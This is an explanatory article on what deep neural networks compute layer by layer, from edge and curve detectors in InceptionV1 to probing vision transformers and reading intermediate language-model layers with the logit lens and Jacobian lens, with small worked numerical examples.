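# What Deep Neural Networks Learn Across Layers, and the Limits of Describing Them by Examples

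## What a layer computes and how training changes it

A deep neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers. Programmers fix the form of the calculation, and a training procedure sets the numbers using a large collection of examples. These networks label photographs, continue text and turn speech into words. They are called "deep" because the calculation runs through many layers in order. Each layer takes a list of numbers and produces a new list, which becomes the input of the next layer. The first list is the raw input, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and the last is the answer, such as a probability for each possible label.

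Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." People often describe what a network has learned by saying that it "learns from examples", or that a part of it is whatever the inputs that activate it most have in common. Judging either description requires some knowledge of what a layer computes and what a training step changes.

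### One layer, one neuron

The standard layer computes

h = σ(Wx + b)

Here x is the incoming list of numbers and h the outgoing one. W is a table of weights with one row for each neuron, b is a list of biases with one for each neuron, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds its bias, and applies σ to the total. The result is the neuron's activation, a word also used for the whole list h. Fleuret's *Multi-Layer Perceptrons* defines an entire network by repeating this formula, using each layer's output as the next layer's x.

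The most popular σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It turns negative totals into 0 and leaves positive totals alone.

Take a neuron whose four inputs are neighbouring pixels in a row, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Its weights are (−1, −1, 1, 1) and its bias is 0. On the pixels (0, 0, 1, 1) the total is 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so the activation is 2. On the uniform white patch (1, 1, 1, 1) the total is −1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 0. The neuron detects an edge, because its total depends on the change from dark to light and not on overall brightness. It detects edges in only one direction, since (1, 1, 0, 0) gives a total of −2, which ReLU turns into 0. With a bias of −1, the sharp edge would still give an activation of 1, but a half-strength edge such as (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) would give 0.

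Without ReLU or a similar nonlinear function between them, several layers can compute nothing that a single layer couldn't. Suppose one layer doubles its input and the next triples it. Together they multiply by six, which one layer could do alone. The same holds for tables of weights. Grosse, in *Multilayer Perceptrons*, shows that three linear layers W₃W₂W₁ can be replaced by one table W′, and so can any number of linear layers. Adding biases does not change this. An exercise in the *Multilayer Perceptrons* chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning is to find a case where extra linear layers make a network less capable. One such case is a middle layer with a single neuron, because everything after it depends on one number.

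The edge detector shows why the nonlinear function matters. A second neuron with the opposite weights, (1, 1, −1, −1), detects edges facing the other way, and a neuron in the next layer can add the two activations. With ReLU, the sum is 2 for a sharp edge in either direction and 0 for a uniform patch, so the two layers together detect an edge whichever way it faces, which neither first-layer neuron can do alone. Without ReLU, the two totals are always exact opposites, and the sum is 0 for every input. Grosse also states the general result that networks with nonlinear functions can approximate any function as closely as one likes. Suitable weights therefore exist, but training is not guaranteed to find them.

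### One training step

Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them slightly, many times. Each adjustment uses a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired output. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by a small amount that depends on the learning rate.

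The smallest case has one weight w, no bias and no σ, so the prediction is w times the input. Let w be 0.5, the input 2 and the target 3, which makes the prediction 1. The loss, taken here as half the squared error, is ½ × (1 − 3)² = 2. The gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to w, equals the error times the input, or (1 − 3) × 2 = −4. It is negative, so raising the weight lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.9. The prediction rises from 1 to 1.8, and the loss drops from 2 to 0.72.

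Each further step on this example reduces the error to 60% of its previous value, so the weight moves towards 1.5, where the prediction is exactly 3. With a learning rate above 0.5, each step would overshoot so far that the error would grow. The network keeps only the weight, not the pair "input 2, target 3", and the pair "input 4, target 6" would also have moved the weight towards 1.5.

With more layers, backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to compute the gradient for every weight. If two weights act in a row, so that the prediction is w₂ × w₁ × input, the gradient for the early weight w₁ is the error times w₂ times the input. The change to an early layer therefore depends on what the later layers currently do with its output. The product also includes the slope of σ once per layer. For the sigmoid, an older S-shaped choice, that slope is at most 0.25, and ten such factors multiply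 to less than one in a million. ReLU's slope is either 0 or 1, which Dive into Deep Learning gives as the reason for using it.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional network, for years the standard design for images, applies the same small set of weights, called a kernel, at every position. The four-pixel neuron would become a convolutional layer if it slid along each row of a picture and recorded its activation at each position. The resulting grid of activations is a feature map, and a real layer has many kernels, each producing its own map. Sharing weights greatly reduces the number needed. One neuron connected to every pixel of a 100 × 100 image needs 10,000 weights, while a 5 × 5 kernel needs only 25. Each kernel covers a small patch of its input, but activations in deeper layers depend on larger areas of the image. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions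 for Images*, two 2 × 2 kernels applied in succession produce a number that depends on nine pixels of the input, which are called its receptive field.

The same chapter trains an edge detector on a 6 × 8 pixel image, white with a black band four columns wide. A hand-written kernel (1, −1) gives 1 at the change from white to black, −1 at the change back, and 0 everywhere else. A second kernel starts from random weights and is trained for ten steps of gradient descent on the squared difference between its output and the hand-written kernel's output. Across versions in four programming libraries, the learned kernels range from (0.99, −0.99) to (1.06, −0.91), all close to the hand-written one. This case is easy because the chapter supplies the correct edge map as the target. Edge detectors also appear in the middle layers of image classifiers, where nobody supplies targets.

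A transformer, the design behind current language models, works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a list of numbers, the token's embedding. From then on every layer adds its output to the running list at each position and does not replace it, which is where, according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), the name "residual stream" comes from. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer in a transformer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: each position computes a set of weights over the positions open to it, and adds in a mixture of their contents according to those weights. The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, then works on each position separately,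 with two weighted sums and a nonlinear function between them. Leaving out a rescaling step,

h′ = h + Attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, a final table of weights converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token. Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers. It can only predict the next token from the current one, so at best it matches how often one token follows another, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack". Anything that depends on earlier context has to come from the layers.

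### Features, probes and ablation

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents and uses. The network may represent it in one neuron or in a combination of neurons. In the two-neuron example above, the sum of the two neurons represents "an edge, whichever way it faces", which neither neuron represents alone. Real networks often spread features over many neurons, and a single neuron can respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Under the definition that Barez and colleagues use, a feature's activation must predict that the property is present, and changing that activation must change what the network does. Researchers test these two conditions with different tools.

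A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a layer's activations, while the network's own weights stay fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the simplest kind, a single weighted sum per class, and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. A layer can only rearrange information about the input that the previous layer already had, so a linear probe measures how accessible a property has become to a simple calculation. They illustrated this with a picture of a lion next to a dump of the raw image file. The file holds at least as much information, but a person can recognize the lion only from the picture.

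A probe can score well even on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio also placed probes in a network for handwritten digits while its weights were still random, and the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% along the layers. A good score is therefore not evidence that training put the information in the layers. Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on random labels and trusting only the difference between the two scores. Even a large difference does not show that later layers use the property.

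For that second condition, researchers use ablation, which means switching off part of the network by setting its activation to zero or to its average value, then measuring what changes. Ablating the first edge neuron would stop the two-layer detector from detecting dark-to-light edges without affecting its detection of light-to-dark ones, which is strong evidence about what the neuron contributes. Finding no change is weaker evidence. Barez and colleagues discuss a closely related method that removes only the information a probe has found. They warn that unchanged performance does not show that the information is unused, because another pathway may preserve the behaviour.

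### Training examples and activating examples

A training example is one item of the data that gradient descent uses to set the weights. Its form depends on the task. For labelled images, it is a picture and its correct class, usually supplied by a person, such as a handwritten digit and the label "7". In next-word prediction, it is a stretch of text and the token that came next. The answers come from the text itself, and a passage of a thousand tokens contains nearly a thousand such problems. In masked audio, it is a recording with some stretches blanked out, and the target comes from the missing stretches. Blanking out different stretches of the same recording makes a new example.

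An activating example is an input that makes a particular neuron or feature respond strongly. Researchers find these examples after training by running many inputs through the network and keeping those that produce the highest activations. This does not change the network, and the inputs need not come from the training data.

In the one-weight network, the training example differs from the top activating example. The only training input is 2, but once training has brought the weight to 1.5, a search over the whole numbers from 1 to 100 would return 100 as the top activating example. Tracing a training example's influence also takes a different method from describing a feature. TracIn, one technique for tracing influence that Barez and colleagues describe, compares gradients at several saved points in the training run to check whether a step on the training example would also have lowered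 the loss on a chosen test example. To describe a feature, an annotator reads the inputs that activate it strongly and summarizes them.

The examples that activate a neuron can overlap with those that trained it, since a researcher may search the training data for activating examples. With ReLU, the slope is 0 when a neuron's total is negative, so under plain gradient descent that example doesn't change the neuron's incoming weights. Only examples that activated the neuron at the time shaped those weights. But a list of the examples that activate the neuron now doesn't show how training produced it, because the weights have changed since then, and an example that the network already gets right produces almost no change however strongly the neuron responds to it.

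The first description, that the network learned from its training examples, is about where the weights came from. It is plainly true of the one-weight network, but how much it explains about behaviour on other inputs is an open question. If that network also has a bias, a weight of 1.5 with bias 0 fits the training example perfectly, but so does a weight of 1 with bias 1. On the input 4, the first pair predicts 6 and the second predicts 5, so fitting the training example does not determine the network's prediction there.

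The second description, that a neuron is what its activating examples show, is about what a trained part of the network computes, regardless of how training produced it. This description is nearly right for the four-pixel neuron. With pixels between 0 and 1, the neuron's single strongest input is the clean edge (0, 0, 1, 1), so "edge detector" is a fair name. But the neuron also outputs 1 on (0, 0, 0, 1), a lone bright pixel at the end of the row, which someone who looked only at the strongest examples would miss.

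## Images: from edges to objects

Image networks are usually described as a hierarchy in which early layers detect edges, later layers detect textures and parts of objects, and the last layers detect whole objects. An edge detector is easy to interpret from its weights because its inputs are pixels. A neuron ten layers later takes its inputs from other neurons, so its weights are hard to interpret without knowing what those neurons respond to.

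The idea of building complex detectors from simple ones predates deep networks. In the late 1950s the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed cats patterns on a screen and recorded from single cells in the visual cortex. "Simple" cells responded to an edge or bar at one orientation in one place, while "complex" cells tolerated shifts in its position. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell combines several simple ones. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima turned this proposal into a computer model, the neocognitron. It alternated layers of pattern detectors with layers that responded when any of several neighbouring detectors did, so it could recognize a character that had moved slightly. Convolutional networks keep this arrangement, but since Yann LeCun's work of 1989 researchers have trained them by backpropagation, which the neocognitron did not use.

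In 2012 a convolutional network won the ImageNet competition, which supplies about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, with an error rate of 16.4% against 26.1% for the runner-up. Nobody knew much about the network's middle layers. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a similar network of eight layers. To find which parts of an image had caused a given activation, they set every other activation in that layer to zero, then ran the network's operations in reverse, down to the pixels. They did this for the nine strongest activations of each feature map across images held back from training. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to entire objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs.

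The pictures also revealed gaps and artifacts in the first two layers of the 2012 network. To fix these, Zeiler and Fergus shrank the first-layer kernels from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7 and moved them two pixels at a time instead of four, and classification improved.

### The layers of InceptionV1

Google researchers introduced InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, in 2014. Few vision networks since then have had their neurons studied as closely. It has three ordinary convolutional layers, conv2d0 to conv2d2, followed by nine "mixed" layers, mixed3a to mixed5b, which each apply kernels of several sizes in parallel. Researchers usually count a whole feature map as one neuron, which gives 1,056 neurons in the first five layers.

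*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) sorts the layers into five stages: edges in conv2d0, textures in mixed3a, patterns in mixed4a, parts in mixed4b and mixed4c, and objects in mixed4d and mixed4e.

Most conv2d0 neurons are either colour-contrast detectors or Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at one orientation. The Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs with opposite weights, like the two edge neurons in the four-pixel example. Some conv2d1 neurons add up both members of a pair, so they respond to an edge whichever side is dark. They also tolerate small shifts in the edge's position, as Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells did. Neurons in conv2d2 combine edges to detect lines, corners and tiny curves. Detectors for larger curves appear in mixed3a, along with detectors for triangles and small circles, some of which work as eye detectors. By mixed3b there are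 detectors for object boundaries and partings in fur, and crude detectors for very small heads.

From mixed4a on, more neurons correspond to things with everyday names. One mixed4a neuron seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also had puzzling, weaker responses at two other angles. After looking through the images that activated it, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues concluded in *Curve Detectors* (2020) that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Mixed4b has wheel and window detectors. A neuron in mixed5a responds to several kinds of balls, even though a golf ball and a football look quite different.

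The five stages are named for the most striking neurons in each layer, but each layer contains a mix of neuron types. Many simple shapes also appear in the "textures" layer, and the first head detectors appear well before the "parts" stage.

### Making an image for a neuron

Many of these names rest partly on feature visualization, which produces an artificial image that activates a chosen neuron strongly. It uses the same calculus as training, but it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels. If a(x) is the neuron's activation on image x, the goal is

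x* = argmax over x of [a(x) − λR(x)]

x* is the image with the highest activation after subtracting the penalty λR(x). R(x) is large for images with unnatural patterns, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The procedure starts from random noise, then repeatedly uses backpropagation to find how the penalized activation changes with each pixel and adjusts each pixel slightly to increase it. For a whole feature map, a(x) is the sum of the map's activations over all positions.

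The four-pixel neuron, with weights (−1, −1, 1, 1), needs no penalty. Suppose the starting noise is (0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6), which gives an activation of 0.2. The activation's slope with respect to each pixel is that pixel's weight. With a step size of 0.1, the next image is (0.4, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7), and the activation rises to 0.6. After five steps, with pixels kept between 0 and 1, the image is the clean edge (0, 0, 1, 1).

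In a deep network, the same procedure without a penalty fills the image with fine, meaningless patterns that still activate the neuron strongly. *Feature Visualization* attributes these patterns partly to kernels that move several pixels at a time and to pooling, which merges neighbouring activations into one number. Both create checkerboard patterns in the gradients.

Regularizers are constraints that make the result readable. The most direct one penalizes fine detail, for instance by setting R to the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. This also penalizes real edges. With λ = 2, the clean edge (0, 0, 1, 1) scores 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, while the blurred edge (0, 0.3, 0.7, 1) scores 1.4 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.72. The optimization would produce a blurred result, even though the sharp edge activates the neuron more.

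Random transformations avoid some of this blurring. Before every step, the program slightly shifts, rotates and rescales the image, so the only patterns that build up are those that still activate the neuron after these changes. In the formula, the average activation over the transformed images replaces a(x). A stronger option is a learned prior, a separate model of what photographs look like, which confines the search to plausible images. The resulting images are the most realistic, but it is hard to tell which features came from the neuron and which from the prior.

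*Feature Visualization* makes most of its images by combining random transformations with a change of coordinates. The optimization adjusts the strength of coarse and fine waves across the whole image instead of single pixels, and it scales the waves so that fine ones don't dominate. Each image took 2,560 steps, and the random transformations were shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling by up to 5%.

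A photograph that activates a neuron also contains many details unrelated to the activation. An optimized image contains far fewer, apart from those the regularizer adds, but it shows only one extreme of the neuron's behaviour and can mislead in other ways.

### How the network detects curves

Ten neurons in mixed3b each respond to curves in a different orientation. *Curve Detectors* tests whether "curve" is the right name, mostly on a single neuron that is active in about 11% of cases. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The images he labelled as curves in the neuron's orientation tended to activate it strongly, and flat or interrupted curves activated it less. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average activation. Some of the rest came from curves too subtle for Cammarata to notice.

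Computer-drawn curves activated the detectors even more strongly than photographs did. Some produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average, and the colour of the curves made little difference. But the detectors were fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawn curve could move the activation by several standard deviations.

The weights show how these neurons work. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined the 5 × 5 grid of weights that connects a smaller curve detector in mixed3a to a mixed3b detector with the same orientation. The positive weights form an arc in the shape of the curve, and the weights around it are small or negative. The mixed3b neuron therefore adds up evidence from each point along the arc that a short stretch of curve is there at the right angle. The weights from small curve detectors with the opposite orientation are negative along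 the same arc.

A simplified version with line detectors shows why this works. An arch rises on the left, is level at the top and falls on the right. A neuron that detects arches could have weights of 1 for a rising line on the left, a level line in the middle and a falling line on the right. It would have weights of −1 for a falling line on the left and a rising line on the right, and a bias of −2.

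- An arch gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1.
- A straight level line matches only in the middle, so the total is 1 − 2 = −1, and ReLU turns it into 0.
- A bowl, which is an arch upside down, gives −1 + 1 − 1 − 2 = −3, which also becomes 0.

In InceptionV1, several layers lie between the edge detectors and the curve detectors. Rohin Shah, who summarizes this work in the Alignment Newsletter, writes that Gabor filters combine into rudimentary lines, these form proper lines and small curves, and those together form the full curve detectors. The circuit, the connected neurons that carry out this computation, has about 50,000 parameters. A brief description is still possible because the ten curve detectors use nearly the same weights in rotated form, so someone who understands one understands most of the rest.

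One of the researchers then set all the weights of a curve-detecting network by hand, without looking at the trained values. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared this network with the trained one on drawn curves and found similar activations across a range of sizes and orientations. Shah points out that the handmade version, unlike the original, was not robust to colours and textures. The explanation therefore accounts for the geometry of curve detection but omits part of what the trained weights do. Olah and colleagues also mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

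### How the network detects cars

A neuron in mixed4c detects cars. Its inputs include detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. Olah and colleagues found that the neuron responds to windows at the top of the area its kernel covers and to wheels at the bottom.

Suppose a car neuron's weights depend on position. A window counts 1 in the top half of the picture and −1 in the bottom half, a wheel counts the other way round, a car body counts 1 anywhere, and the bias is −2. An upright car gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. An upside-down car has the same parts but gives −1 − 1 + 1 − 2 = −3, so the neuron outputs 0. If the weights ignored position, both pictures would give the same activation. This simplified neuron still needs only one wheel, so a detector that works well on photographs can leave out much of what a person means by "car".

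The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs, and has no equally clean car detector. Olah and colleagues call this spreading superposition.

InceptionV1 detects dog heads differently. Over three layers, it has separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads, which inhibit each other. Later neurons combine the two and respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues inferred this structure from the weights and planned to test it later by editing them.

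### Which layers transfer to other images

These circuits come from one network trained on one set of classes. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured how useful each layer remains when the classes change.

Yosinski et al. (2014) split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves, A and B, each with 500 classes and about 645,000 images, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each half. Then they copied the first n layers of the A network into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B from random weights. If the new network did as well as the original B network, the copied layers were general, at least for these two tasks. They did this for every n from 1 to 7 and for four random splits.

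An essential control copied the first n layers from the B network, froze them, and retrained the rest on B. The task was unchanged, so any drop in performance had to come from splitting the network between the frozen and retrained layers.

| Frozen layers | Retrained on the same classes | Retrained on the other classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | No loss | Almost no loss |
| 1 to 3 | Some loss | Slight loss |
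| 1 to 4 or 5 | The largest loss | Clear loss, mostly from the cut |
| 1 to 6 or 7 | Nearly back to normal | Clear loss, mostly from specialization |

Neighbouring layers in the middle of the network had adapted to each other during training, and the new upper layers could not relearn that match while the lower ones stayed fixed. Without the control, this would have made layers 4 and 5 look specialized. Specialization was the main cause of the drop in performance only in layers 6 and 7.

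The drop in accuracy also depended on how different the two tasks were. In a separate experiment, one half held 551 classes of man-made things and the other held 449 classes of natural things. With seven frozen layers, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points, compared with 8 for the random halves. Freezing layers with random weights hurt accuracy even more. It dropped quickly with one or two such layers and was near chance with three or more, although the researchers warned that better training settings might help.

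Transfer improved accuracy when the copied layers could keep learning. Networks that started with the other half's layers and then trained every layer on their own half beat the originals by an average of 1.6 percentage points. Longer training does not explain this gain, because the control networks trained for just as long without a similar improvement.

The experiment supports a gradual change from general to specific, but it measures how useful each layer's features are, not what they represent. Both halves consisted of ImageNet photographs, so "general" here means useful for classifying other photographs of that kind. Layer 2 transfers almost perfectly, but this doesn't show whether its features represent edges, colours or something without a name.

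### Where the sequence is too simple

Early layers contain many detectors that are not intermediate steps between edges and objects. Some neurons in mixed3a respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and smooth areas on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* traces one of these neurons back to conv2d2 and finds that most of the weights connecting it to that layer fall into two groups, one positive on the left and negative on the right, and the other the reverse. These neurons seem to help find object boundaries, because the backgrounds of photographs are often out of focus. Researchers had not predicted them and found them by inspecting the network.

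Another mixed3a neuron detects the absence of colour. Nearly all of its large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so it activates only when those detectors are inactive. Many mixed3b neurons have no simple description at either level, since they respond to some animal body parts and to many other things. In late layers, a neuron that responds to an object may depend more on the object's texture than on its shape.

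Depth is also a poor measure of complexity. Even in InceptionV1, neurons in the same mixed layer can have different receptive fields, because small and large kernels run side by side. Residual networks, a later convolutional design, go further. They have skip connections, which add each block's input to its output, much as a transformer's layers add to the residual stream. After two blocks the running total is

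h₂ = h₀ + f₁(h₀) + f₂(h₁)

where h₁ is the total after the first block. The third block receives this sum, so it can use h₀ almost directly, including any edges in it, and combine them with features that took two blocks to compute. A feature's layer thus limits how many steps of computation can lie behind it, but the actual number may be much smaller.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer applies the transformer design to images. The common version, ViT-B/16, has 12 layers. It cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and treats each patch as a token. Many versions add an extra token, called CLS, which collects information about the whole image.

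In a vision transformer, any patch can take in information from any other patch in the first layer. A stack of n convolutional layers with 3 × 3 kernels covers only 2n + 1 pixels across, so without pooling or larger steps it would need 112 layers to span an image 224 pixels wide. *From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) reports that Raghu and colleagues (2021) found that vision transformers do use global information earlier than convolutional networks. Yet *LSA-PAST* (2026), which uses earlier studies to justify a training method, describes the first four layers as highly local and similar to early convolutional filters. Both descriptions can be true because each layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, and some can use information from nearby patches while others use information from across the image.

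Layer-by-layer studies from 2026 mostly agree that simple local properties become readable in earlier layers than broader properties do. They also find that much of the spatial information declines again in the last layers, and that how a network was trained changes what happens in its later layers.

Sanghavi placed linear probes after every layer of a ViT-B/16 trained only to classify images. One probe predicted whether a patch contained a boundary that human annotators had marked, and another predicted the patch's distance from the camera.

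| After layer | Boundary score (1 is perfect) | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before the first layer) | 0.456 | 1.13 m |
| 3 | 0.817 | 1.08 m |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.88 m |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.88 m |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.99 m |

In this network, distance becomes readable about one layer after boundaries. By layer 3 the boundary probe had made 96% of its total improvement and the distance probe only 20%, but by layer 4 the distance probe had made 95%. This rise is more informative than the peaks, which Sanghavi takes as evidence of a hierarchy. Sanghavi puts the peak for distance at layer 8, two to three layers after the peak for boundaries. The later peak is weak evidence because the distance errors at layers 5 and 8 are identical to four decimal places.

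The decline at the end is clearer. At layer 12, the trained network scored 0.617 for boundaries, hardly better than the score of about 0.59 for a network with random weights. The last layer has to support a class label, and a label such as "tabby cat" doesn't require the exact position of every outline.

Sanghavi also removed the direction in the activations that the distance probe reads, and the probe's error rose by 49% to 165%. Removing random directions barely changed the error. Because this test measured only the probe's error, it doesn't show that the network uses distance to classify images.

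*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) gives another reason for caution about early layers. It tests whether probes can tell an object from its background, and for most models, probes on the middle layers did best. Probes on early layers beat chance on natural images but fell to around chance on artificial test images, so they had probably relied on cues that happen to correlate with objects in photographs.

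Training can also move features between layers. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on activations from many points in training. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents activations using a few features from a large dictionary. They compared how strongly features responded to the same images at different layers and times. Features moved mostly early in training, and more often to shallower layers than to deeper ones. Deeper layers also settled sooner than shallow ones.

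In Zeiler and Fergus's convolutional network, by contrast, the lower layers settled first, within a few passes through the data, while the upper ones needed 40 to 50. The two results don't directly conflict, because Zeiler and Fergus tracked the image that most activated each feature map, whereas Järve and colleagues compared responses across a whole dataset and looked only at the CLS token. In the first layers, that token has had few layers in which to collect information from the patches, so it may poorly reflect what they contain.

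Networks of the same design can also differ in their later layers. *What Should EEG Be Aligned To?* (2026) maps the CLS token's attention in seven ViT-B/16 networks. In one of them, attention is scattered over edges and textures in the first three layers and concentrates on the main object by the middle layers. In the deeper layers of CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, a few patches instead receive a large share of the attention. *CoME-VL* (2026) reports a similar contrast between two other networks. The most informative attention maps are in the early layers of SigLIP2, which was trained on images with text, and in layers 10 to 23 of DINOv3, which was trained on images alone. Attention maps show where a layer takes information from, but not what it computes from that information.

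## Text: what successive layers of a language model do

A language model gives the word "bank" the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the residual stream at that position, and this prediction can depend on everything that came before. Researchers often divide the layers in between into three stages: early layers that join pieces of words and use nearby context, middle layers that represent concepts and intermediate results, and late layers that turn these into a prediction.

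### From word pieces to concepts

In the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies the basketball player. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains how models combine the two in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). At the position of "Jordan", the stream comes to contain both "this token is Jordan" and "the previous token is Michael". The MLPs use this combination to look up facts about the player and add them to the stream.

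A single neuron could recognize the name "Michael Jordan" much as the edge detector recognized an edge. Suppose the neuron has a bias of −1 and weights of 1 each for "this token is Jordan" and "the previous token is Michael". The full name gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, while "Jordan" in a sentence about the country gives 1 − 1 = 0. The neuron's outgoing weights can then add "basketball" to the stream. Real models usually spread this computation over many neurons.

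At the "Jordan" position, attention cannot use later tokens, so the lookup cannot depend on the words "plays the sport of". The residual stream there also receives facts irrelevant to this sentence, such as "Chicago". When the model reaches "of", attention retrieves the sport, and the late layers turn it into the predicted token.

The middle stage is harder to observe because a concept need not match any word in the prompt. Zhang, Shen and colleagues studied it in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) using patterns of repeated words, mainly in the open Qwen3 models. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow the pattern ABBA but share no words. For each layer, the researchers trained a probe on one vocabulary to recognize the pattern from what that layer adds to the stream, then tested it on the other vocabulary. The probes transferred best in the middle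 layers, where probes for the visible word did worse. Middle layers therefore add more information about how words relate to each other than about which words they are. The stream may still contain the words, since these probes read only what each layer adds.

*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a few worked examples and then a description such as "Earth's natural satellite", for which the right answer is "moon". In Llama-3.1 70B, the main directions along which activations differed between concepts changed quickly up to about layers 36 to 40, roughly halfway through the network, and then stayed similar from layer to layer. Representations of more abstract concepts seem to stabilize in a similar way. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (Shou and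 Guan, 2026) found that representations of jealousy became stable in the middle to late layers of eight models.

The stages have no sharp boundaries. Zhang and colleagues also scored attention heads, a layer's parallel attention calculations, by whether they mostly combine or preserve information. In one Qwen3 model, the heads that mostly combine information were concentrated in the middle layers. But when the researchers scored the MLPs alone, the scores changed gradually across layers.

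### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Some questions need a fact that appears in neither the question nor the answer. A model can complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" in two ways, and the output doesn't show which one it used. It could use a direct association between Dallas and Austin, which often appear in the same texts, or it could first work out that the state is Texas and then look up its capital.

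Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced this prompt through Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Between the input and the output, features (directions in the model's activations) for Texas became active and combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had used only a direct association with Dallas, it would still have answered "Austin", because the prompt still contained "Dallas".

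The residual stream starts with the words of the prompt. One group of layers adds "Texas", and a later group uses "Texas" together with "capital" to add "Austin". The second lookup has to come after the first because it uses the first one's result. The swap shows that this route affects the answer, but a direct association could also contribute to "Austin" on the unmodified prompt.

### Reading words from the middle of the network

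To look for "Texas" in the middle of a network, researchers need to translate activations into words. The simplest method is the logit lens, which applies the model's own final step to an earlier layer:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and norm is the rescaling the model applies before its final step. W_U is the final table of weights, with one row per token, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. These probabilities are the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

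The explainer *J-Space* (2026) applies the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the top tokens are ordinary continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer represents "spider" in the same direction as the last layer does. Layers can change these directions as well as add to the stream, so the method becomes less reliable the earlier the layer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from Anthropic, corrected for this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. For each layer, the researchers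 calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The slope measures how a small change to the stream at layer ℓ and position t affects the final stream at position t′, which is either the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts that resemble the training text. The lens then applies J_ℓ before the model's final step:

JLens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

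If J_ℓ leaves every activation unchanged, this is the logit lens.

A two-number stream shows the difference, leaving out the rescaling. Suppose a middle layer stores "Texas" in the first number, and the stream there is (2, 0). In the final table, the first number is the score for "the" and the second is the score for "Texas", so the logit lens gives "the" a score of 2 and "Texas" a score of 0. Now suppose the later layers move most of the first number into the second, so that each unit added to the first number in the middle layer adds, on average, 0.1 to the first number at the end and 0.9 to the second. Applying J_ℓ to (2, 0) gives (0.2, 1.8), so "the" now scores 0.2 and "Texas" scores 1.8.

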